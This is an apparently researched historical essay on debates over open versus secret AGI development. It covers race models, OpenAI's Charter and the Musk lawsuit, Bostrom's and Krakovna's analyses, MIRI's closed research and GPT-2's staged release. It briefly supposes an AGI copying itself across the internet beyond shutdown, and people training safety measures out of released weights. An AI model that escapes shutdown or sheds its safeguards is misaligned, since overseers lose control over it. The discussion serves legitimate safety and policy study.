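If *p* is 1%, the chance of a premature launch is 1% with one holder, about 63% with a hundred, and over 99% with five hundred. Real people influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the chance still tends to rise with the number of holders. Improving the average holder's judgement helps less than one might hope, because the outcome depends heavily on the holder with the worst judgement.

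The commenter would have liked trustworthy people to study the code in a controlled place without being able to take it away, an early version of structured access. Even this seemed risky to the commenter, because telling anyone about an AGI would attract spies and attackers.

Another commenter defended openness as a way to stop any one organisation from getting far ahead, arguing that there would be a race whether or not people shared code.

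The first commenter answered with four conditions that openness would need in order to work as a defence, and guessed a probability for each. AI must never improve in a sudden leap (0.4). No bad organisation may combine the public code with secret improvements (0.2). Rival AIs must stay in a stable balance of power at every stage (0.05). And nobody may be able to make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5). Multiplied together, they give

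0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002

or one chance in 500. The defender fully expected some organisations to keep secrets, and thought that openness would still make a corrupt monopoly less likely. The calculation rests on guesses, like the one in the EURISKO dispute, and it also leaves out the alternative. Closed development has conditions of its own: the team with the secret has to be competent and well-meaning, keep the code from thieves, and stay ahead of everyone else.

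The defender also pointed out that users can "fork" open-source software, which means copying it and developing their own version. The first commenter replied that a fork saves people from being stuck with bad software but does nothing about someone else's dangerous AI. The defender answered by citing programmers who had recently forked an office program to make LibreOffice because they feared what its new owner, Oracle, would do with it. The defender added that people with a good AI of their own could anticipate attacks and build defences.

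### Asking both camps for proof

OpenCog should have been the easier project to check, since its code was public. But in about 2011, a LessWrong user who had tried to contribute complained that Goertzel's company, Novamente, was keeping huge parts of the code private, and that nobody could compile or run the rest. One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusation spurious, replying that the project's website had instructions for compiling the code and that the developers had released all the major features as they cleaned them up in 2008 and 2009. The leader acknowledged that some interesting features existed only in Novamente, but said the company had written them in a hurry for commercial contracts and that rewriting them was easier.

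The two sides then got closer. The user had downloaded the code in November 2009, when it still contained comments about certain pieces that Novamente hadn't released, and accepted that things might have improved since. A developer replied that the core had always compiled and worked without the missing pieces. It could run a virtual pet in an online world, and a laboratory in China was using it to control a small robot. The developer also admitted that the programming interface was very hard to understand.

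This exchange supports some of what Yudkowsky had said ten years earlier. A virtual pet did little to attract volunteers, and the user had felt that contributing meant getting hired or working one's way into the inner circle. But publication also let a stranger look at the code, point to gaps in it and get specific answers, whereas sceptics argued about EURISKO for decades without any code to look at. The code couldn't show that OpenCog would ever lead to AGI, but it gave a rough idea of the project's progress, which was limited.

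The Singularity Institute faced a broader demand for evidence. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, a charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to the Institute. The Institute hoped to develop AI, and a theory of how to make it friendly, before anyone else could develop AI. Its supporters also seemed to think that its staff reasoned unusually well. Karnofsky wanted a sign of this that outsiders could recognise, such as endorsements from impressive people or harmless inventions, preferably profitable ones. He didn't ask for source code, and there may have been little to ask for, since he observed that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of it.

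Karnofsky wanted tests for safety reasons, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He thought that if the Institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its AI was friendly and switched the AI on, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. His objection also counts against Hibbard's position, since publishing the design would mainly add reviewers. Karnofsky preferred to build "tools" that would work like Google Maps, where the program works out the best option and displays it, and a person decides whether to act on it. People could then experiment before they trusted a machine to act by itself.

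In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, agreed that its arguments were often vague, that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He refused to develop commercial products as a test because they would distract from the mission. He explained that research on events thirty years away doesn't produce quick results and that a Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, so the Institute had concentrated on finding supporters first.

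Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they left a donor with almost nothing to check, and a project that keeps its work private depends more than most on outsiders' trust. The Institute's record gave donors another reason for doubt, because former employees had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080. Muehlhauser replied that courts had since ordered them to repay the money and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. Still, Goertzel and Pitt had warned that a closed group's own members might betray it, and the Institute, which aspired to guard the most dangerous program in the world, had failed to prevent a theft from its own accounts.

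Some of the Institute's defenders suspected that people who asked for more evidence would always find something else to ask for. That can be true of sceptics, but it is hard to say of Karnofsky, who listed what would change his mind and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

### Sudden takeoff and cheap copies

Much of this dispute seems to depend on whether to expect a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself from about human level to far beyond it in perhaps days or minutes. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) summarised the Institute's case as the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff, and would then probably have no place for humans. He thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, which he didn't. Karnofsky also doubted that there would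 be a "discrete jump" to AGI, and said that nobody seemed to have argued publicly that one was likely.

Muehlhauser answered that the case for worrying about AI didn't need a hard takeoff. Machines would eventually do most tasks, they wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted, and research could improve the odds of a good outcome. The change might also be fast if the computers needed to run an AGI already existed by the time someone worked out the software, because the world could then go from one AGI to ten billion as fast as people could copy files. He called this a "computing overhang".

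The hastiest-party argument, in its original form, needs something like a hard takeoff. The first AGI to launch "wins" only if nobody can catch up with it. If progress is gradual, a premature launch is more like a serious accident, and others with comparable systems can respond. But a sudden takeoff would also worsen the danger Hibbard feared, because the owners of a secret AGI would have no rivals. A hard takeoff would therefore make both publication and secrecy more dangerous, so expecting one doesn't settle whether to publish.

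The cost of running an AGI is a better guide to whether publication helps or hurts safety. If it needs a machine that only a few governments and companies can afford, publication adds few people who could launch it and many who could find its faults. If it runs on ordinary computers, *n* in the formula above could be in the millions. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) judged an existential catastrophe much more likely if more than a small number of well-resourced groups could create AGI, and suggested more work on secrecy and information security. Hibbard's answer about malicious users, that democratic governments would win the race because they have the most resources, also depends on high costs. Their advantage shrinks if a hobbyist's computer is enough.

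Even without a takeoff, releasing a system can be dangerous if it is cheap to run. Someone with a moderately capable system might do something irreversible, such as releasing a virus, before anyone could respond. Goertzel now accepts this. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he listed seven conditions that determine whether open or closed development is safer, including the speed of takeoff, whether AGI will need giant computers that governments can watch, and whether one person can copy the system and run it alone.

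He still favours openness, but his view is now closer to that of his old critics. He opposes simply publishing a model's weights, because anyone can download them, train away the safety measures and run the result. His own system, Hyperon, is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world, which would make it impossible to control through hardware. To compensate, he wants most of its intelligence to come from a shared network whose common knowledge every participant keeps improving. Someone who copied the code would not get the network, so the copy would fall behind. This is at least an attempt to design a safeguard, whereas in 2012 he and Pitt relied on terrorists being poor engineers.

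Goertzel's argument also supports his own project, and he wrote only that he was increasingly optimistic that his team would soon outperform the large companies' models in important practical ways. He acknowledged that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network for itself, and that the richest participants might take control of its governance. An attacker also would not need to match the main network's overall abilities. Goertzel imagined terrorists using a copy only a tenth as intelligent to design a plague, then waiting out the month in a bunker.

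## Openness as a strategy: OpenAI's founding, Bostrom's analysis and MIRI's closed research, 2013 to 2018

Before 2012, people arguing about open-source AGI mostly asked who could be trusted with the program. In 2013 three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how rival teams would behave if each knew how far the others had got. Their answer suggested that even an honest progress report could make everyone less safe, which made openness a question of strategy as well as principle. Over the next five years, OpenAI was founded with openness in its name and then began to back away from openness, and MIRI stopped publishing most of its research.

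### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes would be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

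A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can stay behind and hope the leader's AI works, which is worth

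*s*(1 − *e*)

It can also cut its own precautions until it overtakes. To make up the gap, its safety has to fall just below *s* − *d*. Since it then wins the race, that number is also its chance of success, and overtaking is worth almost

*s* − *d*

The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team.

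With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team gets 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the trailing team would get 0.3 by staying behind and nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

This leaves both teams worse off. If the leader took every precaution and the other team let it win, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the other team would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader is that careful, the trailing team can get almost 0.8 by cutting corners and winning, so without some agreement they end up back at 60%.

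The paper compares this public-information case with two others: one in which each team knows only its own capability, and one in which nobody knows even that. It spreads the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than recklessness. Applying the paper's formulas to a few cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
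|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has no special reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak does have one, though it can win only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if another team is close behind.

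In the top two rows, where enmity is moderate and recklessness brings a large advantage, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. The paper acknowledges the exception and suggests encouraging teams to share more in such cases.

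The alarming percentages also depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, only the first AI counts, so the runner-up can't repair the damage or build a rival. Each unit of caution reduces progress by one unit, although in practice some safety work makes a system more useful. The teams know exactly how risky their shortcuts are, and they can't bargain, inspect one another or punish broken promises. Real developers disagree about the risks, and an optimist would take more of them than the model predicts. Armstrong and colleagues said that agreements, mergers and greater trust could reduce the danger.

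No one can easily choose the conditions in the safest column, either. In 2013 the researchers could argue that real teams were close to those conditions, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare their models' test scores in public are much further from them.

In the model, openness means only that teams learn about one another's capabilities, as they might from a demonstration. Publishing source code would also let the trailing team catch up. If the leader's code cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the level of safety it could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. A developer who accepts the model therefore has some reason to hesitate before proving its progress to sceptics, and a much stronger reason not to give them the code.

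### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. It announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes an interview in which Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He argued that if everyone had it, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Hibbard and Goertzel had defended openness for much the same reason, but OpenAI had rich backers and well-known researchers.

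In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised less openness than its name suggested. It said it would encourage researchers to publish, which left them and their managers free not to, and it didn't commit to releasing an AGI if it built one.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected within a week in the essay *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a Dr Good, who wants to make sure an AI is safe before finishing it, and a Dr Amoral, who doesn't care. If Dr Good is ahead and works in private, there may be time to do the safety work. If Dr Good publishes everything along the way, Dr Amoral can copy it, skip the safety work and finish first. Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were worrying too much about the wrong people controlling AI and too little about nobody being able to control it.

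This argument resembles the hastiest-party argument of 2010, and as Alexander recognised, it too matters most if AI improves very suddenly. It also assumes that the careful researcher is ahead. If Dr Amoral were ahead, Dr Good would benefit from a custom of publishing everything, though Dr Amoral might not follow it.

OpenAI's founders were discussing the essay within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied to it in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. He granted that if AI took off suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He wrote that it would therefore make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't have to share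 the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever's position was reasonable and follows from Alexander's argument. But OpenAI was only three weeks old, and the public had heard almost nothing about openness being temporary. People who joined, donated or approved because of the name could not have known that the founders already expected to publish less. The email became public only in March 2024, when OpenAI released it to defend itself against Musk.

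OpenAI announced the change in its Charter of April 2018. It said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Less than a year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

The Charter also addressed the danger of a race. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the racing model, this amounts to a merger, which removes a competitor and gives the leader room for more precautions. The commitment would be hard to carry out because OpenAI would have to know how close a rival was, which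 rivals have good reason to hide. It would also have to judge the rival's values fairly, even though an unfavourable judgement would let it keep racing.

### The lawsuit over OpenAI's founding purpose

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024. In his first complaint, he argued that the secrecy around GPT-4, then its leading model, breached what he called the founding agreement. He withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court in August 2024. By the trial, the dispute was mainly about money and control. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan for a non-profit and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he couldn't have sole control.

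On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, Musk conceded in testimony that in September 2020, after Microsoft's investment, he had tweeted that OpenAI seemed like "the opposite of open". OpenAI's lawyers used this and other admissions to argue that he had doubts well before August 2021, the key date for the statute of limitations.

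Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to be open, and even a successful appeal might not settle what it owed the public. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that the jury ruled on timing, not on whether the complaint was right, and says the appeal judges will probably consider a similarly narrow question.

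Altman's testimony repeated much of OpenAI's original argument, even though the company had moved away from open publishing. AP quotes him as saying that the founders hadn't thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. In 2015 Musk had proposed wide access to AI as the way to prevent such control. By 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and kept its most capable models on its own servers, so the public had to rely on the company's governance to prevent it.

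### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Sutskever had distinguished between sharing the benefits of AI and sharing the science. Bostrom's paper, which was circulating by the summer of 2016, made much finer distinctions. A developer can be open to different degrees about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, for example by installing webcams so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings. Bostrom used "openness" on its own to mean promptly releasing all the relevant code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

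Bostrom thought the short-run effects of openness were mostly good, though slight because so much was already public. Once someone has written a program, others can use it at almost no extra cost, so publication spreads existing techniques more widely. He made an exception for dangerous applications such as autonomous weapons, but observed that most AI research was too general for anyone to separate the harmful uses from the rest.

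The medium run is harder to judge because openness also affects how much research people do. If a rule or custom required every developer to share research, companies might invest less, since competitors could copy their discoveries. But the inventor of a technique would still have a head start while others learned to use it, and might own something it made more valuable, such as ore deposits that a new mining method opened up. Open research also avoids duplicated work. Bostrom couldn't say whether required sharing would speed up progress or slow it down, but he thought a single developer who voluntarily shared basic research would probably speed it up.

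Bostrom also gave a selfish motive for publishing. Talented young researchers want to show what they can do, so they prefer employers who let them publish. A company may choose openness to recruit them, whether or not it cares about scientific progress or the public. Sutskever had given the same reason in his email, which was still private. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating a laboratory's publications as a sign of its principles, because it may stop publishing when it no longer needs help with recruiting.

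Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to make sure the people who control it use it for the common good. Openness affects both by speeding up AI development and making the race to develop it closer.

Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI development only modestly. Faster progress would bring benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people alive today, since almost 1% of them die each year. Superintelligent AI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. But faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research would probably be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would help it less than the rest of the field.

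Bostrom worried more that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and sharing data as well would remove one of those differences. Several teams might then be nearly level at the end, and the leader could lose its lead by being careful. Suppose that an AI needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A leader with a year's advantage can do the work and still come first, but a leader with a month's advantage may lose to a less careful competitor. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the handicap for long enough to find a better method or reach an agreement with the others.

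The closer race helps with the political problem because, as Musk argued, it makes one developer less likely to capture all the benefits of AI. Bostrom accepted this but doubted that openness would reliably favour ordinary people. If computing power is scarce, open algorithms give the advantage to the governments and companies that can buy the most hardware. If hardware is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to everything others have published and win.

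A world with many independent AI developers is also harder to coordinate. Bostrom's example was a technology that makes attack much cheaper than defence, such as an engineered microbe that costs little to make but a great deal to guard against. He expected that with many possible makers, someone would eventually release it, so he was reluctant to assume that preventing a monopoly would make the world safe.

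Some people hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom answered that having many powerful AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them serve humans, just as competition among *Homo sapiens* did little to protect other human species from extinction. Openness might also weaken this check, because developers who build on the same public code may all copy the same flaw.

Bostrom thought developers should probably be open about their safety measures, which would help other people build safe systems, and about their goals, which would let others judge what a project was trying to do. But he thought openness about source code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities could make the race between developers dangerously close. He favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

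Sharing a company's plans and safety tests is a better response to most people who ask to see the source than publishing everything or refusing. Someone who distrusts the company's intentions learns more from these than from its training code. This is less satisfying to someone who simply doubts that AGI is near, because they would want evidence of capability, which Bostrom was unsure about releasing.

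The argument's weakest step is assuming that a leader with time to spare will spend it on safety. In the racing model the leader does so automatically, because it wants only a successful AI. A real company might use a year's lead to release products sooner or raise more money. Secrecy preserves the leader's option to pause, but the leader still has to choose to do so, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it intends to.

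### Technical and strategic information

Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) sorted these kinds of openness into two groups in *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. One group was technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and the other was strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. Following Bostrom, Krakovna considered strategic information generally good to share, but thought that sharing technical information, though useful in the short run, could intensify a race later.

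Papers and data seemed more important to science than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. A neural network depends on many settings that a paper may not explain properly, and it can behave differently on different computers. That also makes papers poor evidence for a sceptic, who may be unable to tell a false result from a true one that is hard to reproduce.

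Krakovna thought that releasing all the code for an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", especially before thorough testing. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might be impossible to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet. But researchers needed to share some code to get credit for their work and let others repeat it. Krakovna proposed publishing the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, without the code that pursues it. The public could then check whether an AGI's goals were acceptable without being able to build one.

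The idea suits a system whose designers write its aims as a formula, but it fits today's language models poorly, because no one can tell from their main training objective, predicting text, whether a model will lie to its users. A company can publish how it wants its model to behave, but outsiders have to test the model to find out whether it behaves that way.

Krakovna also admitted that it is hard to verify how much technical information an organisation shares, or to enforce either secrecy or openness. Krakovna still wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines, and saw little downside in writing them. Without a way to check compliance, however, companies that followed the guidelines would give up an advantage to those that only claimed to.

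### MIRI closes its research

Bostrom and Krakovna both assumed that a developer could sort information into kinds and treat each differently. In November 2018 MIRI said it often couldn't separate them in its own work. MIRI studied the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, which Bostrom would presumably have wanted it to share. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

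The policy came with a new research programme. Since 2014, MIRI had mostly published mathematics about idealised reasoners. It now also wanted to write software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and to look for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights, that people could understand and aim from the start. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

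He used two comparisons to explain why such research might be dangerous to publish. Interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower limit for each result, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. A good theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and it could take five or ten years to find out which. MIRI therefore wanted to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

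This worry depends on AGI being fairly far off. Soares acknowledged that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence anyone's work on capabilities. Many people at MIRI thought AGI could plausibly be that close, but they disagreed about timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

His other reasons were about how researchers think. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed that they held back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave, and people reported that they could think more freely. They could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Working privately would also save the time they had spent explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, who often misunderstood them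 and had little use for them. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of the nineteenth-century physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

The evidence for all this was thin. Researchers who feel more productive working in private may be right, but they may also be missing criticism that would reveal their mistakes. The comparison with Faraday also has a problem, because Maxwell could produce his equations only after reading Faraday's work, which he might never have seen if Faraday had kept his notebooks private.

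Soares said openly that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, help people elsewhere and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. He was casual even about the papers that MIRI did intend to publish. He said he had solved the original version of a known problem about AIs that build other AIs, and that a paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

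One donor, who had given to MIRI for years and published an annual review of AI safety charities, declined to give in 2018 because MIRI disclosed too little for the donor to assess its work. The objection resembles Karnofsky's from 2012, when he asked for some achievement that outsiders could recognise. MIRI had published a good deal of theory in the six years between, but its supporters once again had to rely mostly on MIRI's own opinion of its work.

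Secrecy also affected MIRI's own researchers. Jessica Taylor, who used to work there, wrote in 2021 that researchers had been discouraged even from asking one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. If her experience was typical, the policy restricted discussion among the people whose thinking it was supposed to free.

In 2018 Soares explained that MIRI was leaving outreach to others so that it could concentrate on research. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as its main effort. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected research on controlling AI to succeed in time.

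Ambitious research often fails when it's done openly too, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, and MIRI deserves credit for admitting that the work had failed. No one can tell whether the policy kept something dangerous from spreading. But the 2020 announcement didn't explain what the researchers had tried or why it hadn't worked. Anyone else who wanted to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand could learn that MIRI had spent about three years on the problem, but not which approaches to avoid.

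## GPT-2 and the first staged release, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it, saying that people might misuse it. No prominent laboratory had withheld a language model for that reason before. OpenAI quoted its Charter, which had warned that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Until then, people arguing about openness had mostly discussed programs that did not yet exist, but outsiders could test GPT-2, copy it and see what happened after its release.

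### What OpenAI published and held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the original GPT. Given the opening of a news story, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that a good passage usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

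OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest version of GPT-2. It held back the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

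The February announcement didn't mention stages. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it put out a larger version, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The sequence looks more improvised than it does in OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which presents the February release as the first step of a staged process.

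| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| 20 August | 774 million | First edition of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and the updated report |

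(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.) Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

Before releasing the largest versions, OpenAI shared them with researchers at four institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Solaiman and colleagues found this slow because each agreement took a lot of negotiation. Adding partners would also have made a leak more likely.

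### What the researchers measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the most readable outputs. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

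The second study had no human editor. The researchers gave each of the three larger versions the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and cleaned up the results automatically. For each version, they showed 200 people one story each. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers couldn't follow the logic, and one noticed that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

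The last two scores were too close to tell apart statistically, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the largest version. But if a developer compares each model only with its previous release, every step can look small even when the total change is large. Credibility had risen more with the 774-million-parameter version, and Kreps and McCain wrote up that result in October, two months after OpenAI had released the model.

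OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple program that looked at single words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, when guessing would score 50%. A detector that OpenAI built on another company's language model was right about 95% of the time for the largest version.

When machine-written posts are rare, most of the posts flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy can be false alarms. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four in five of the posts it flags will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all of the machine's posts and wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI had estimated in August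 that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Further training of the generator can also make detection less accurate. In one of OpenAI's tests, training GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut the accuracy of a detection method from about 84% to 76%.

The Middlebury researchers trained four versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing, one each for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and found that each soon picked up its movement's vocabulary and arguments. This showed that someone could misuse the model, so OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it, and they seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's warning in February had prompted them.

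By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that this was weak evidence about governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan their work on public forums. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

### The critics and the copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open" by spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, liked the work but pointed out that withholding the model made it seem more impressive while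 preventing anyone from checking.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made the fullest case on his blog. He had trained networks to generate fake product reviews in 2015 and took the danger seriously. But he thought GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. He suspected that OpenAI had arranged the press coverage, which included a Wired headline calling the model too dangerous to make public. OpenAI's announcement didn't use those words. A commenter objected that OpenAI had admitted others would soon catch up and wanted only to buy time for a discussion. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start that discussion.

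OpenAI had some defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that researchers could make lasting progress only if they considered how people might misuse their models. OpenAI's defenders and those who accused it of seeking publicity could both be right, since a laboratory can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the attention. But OpenAI made itself hard to defend by demonstrating the full model to journalists while researchers who wanted to study fake news had only the weakest one.

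The critics were right about copying. Later in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2*, the paper they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. OpenAI hadn't fully explained how it filtered its dataset, so they rebuilt it from links on Reddit as best they could. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They argued that the delay was pointless because anyone malicious could do the same.

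They succeeded partly by adapting code that another university team had already published, and they kept most of its settings. Their work showed that withholding one model does little when other groups publish nearly everything needed to build it.

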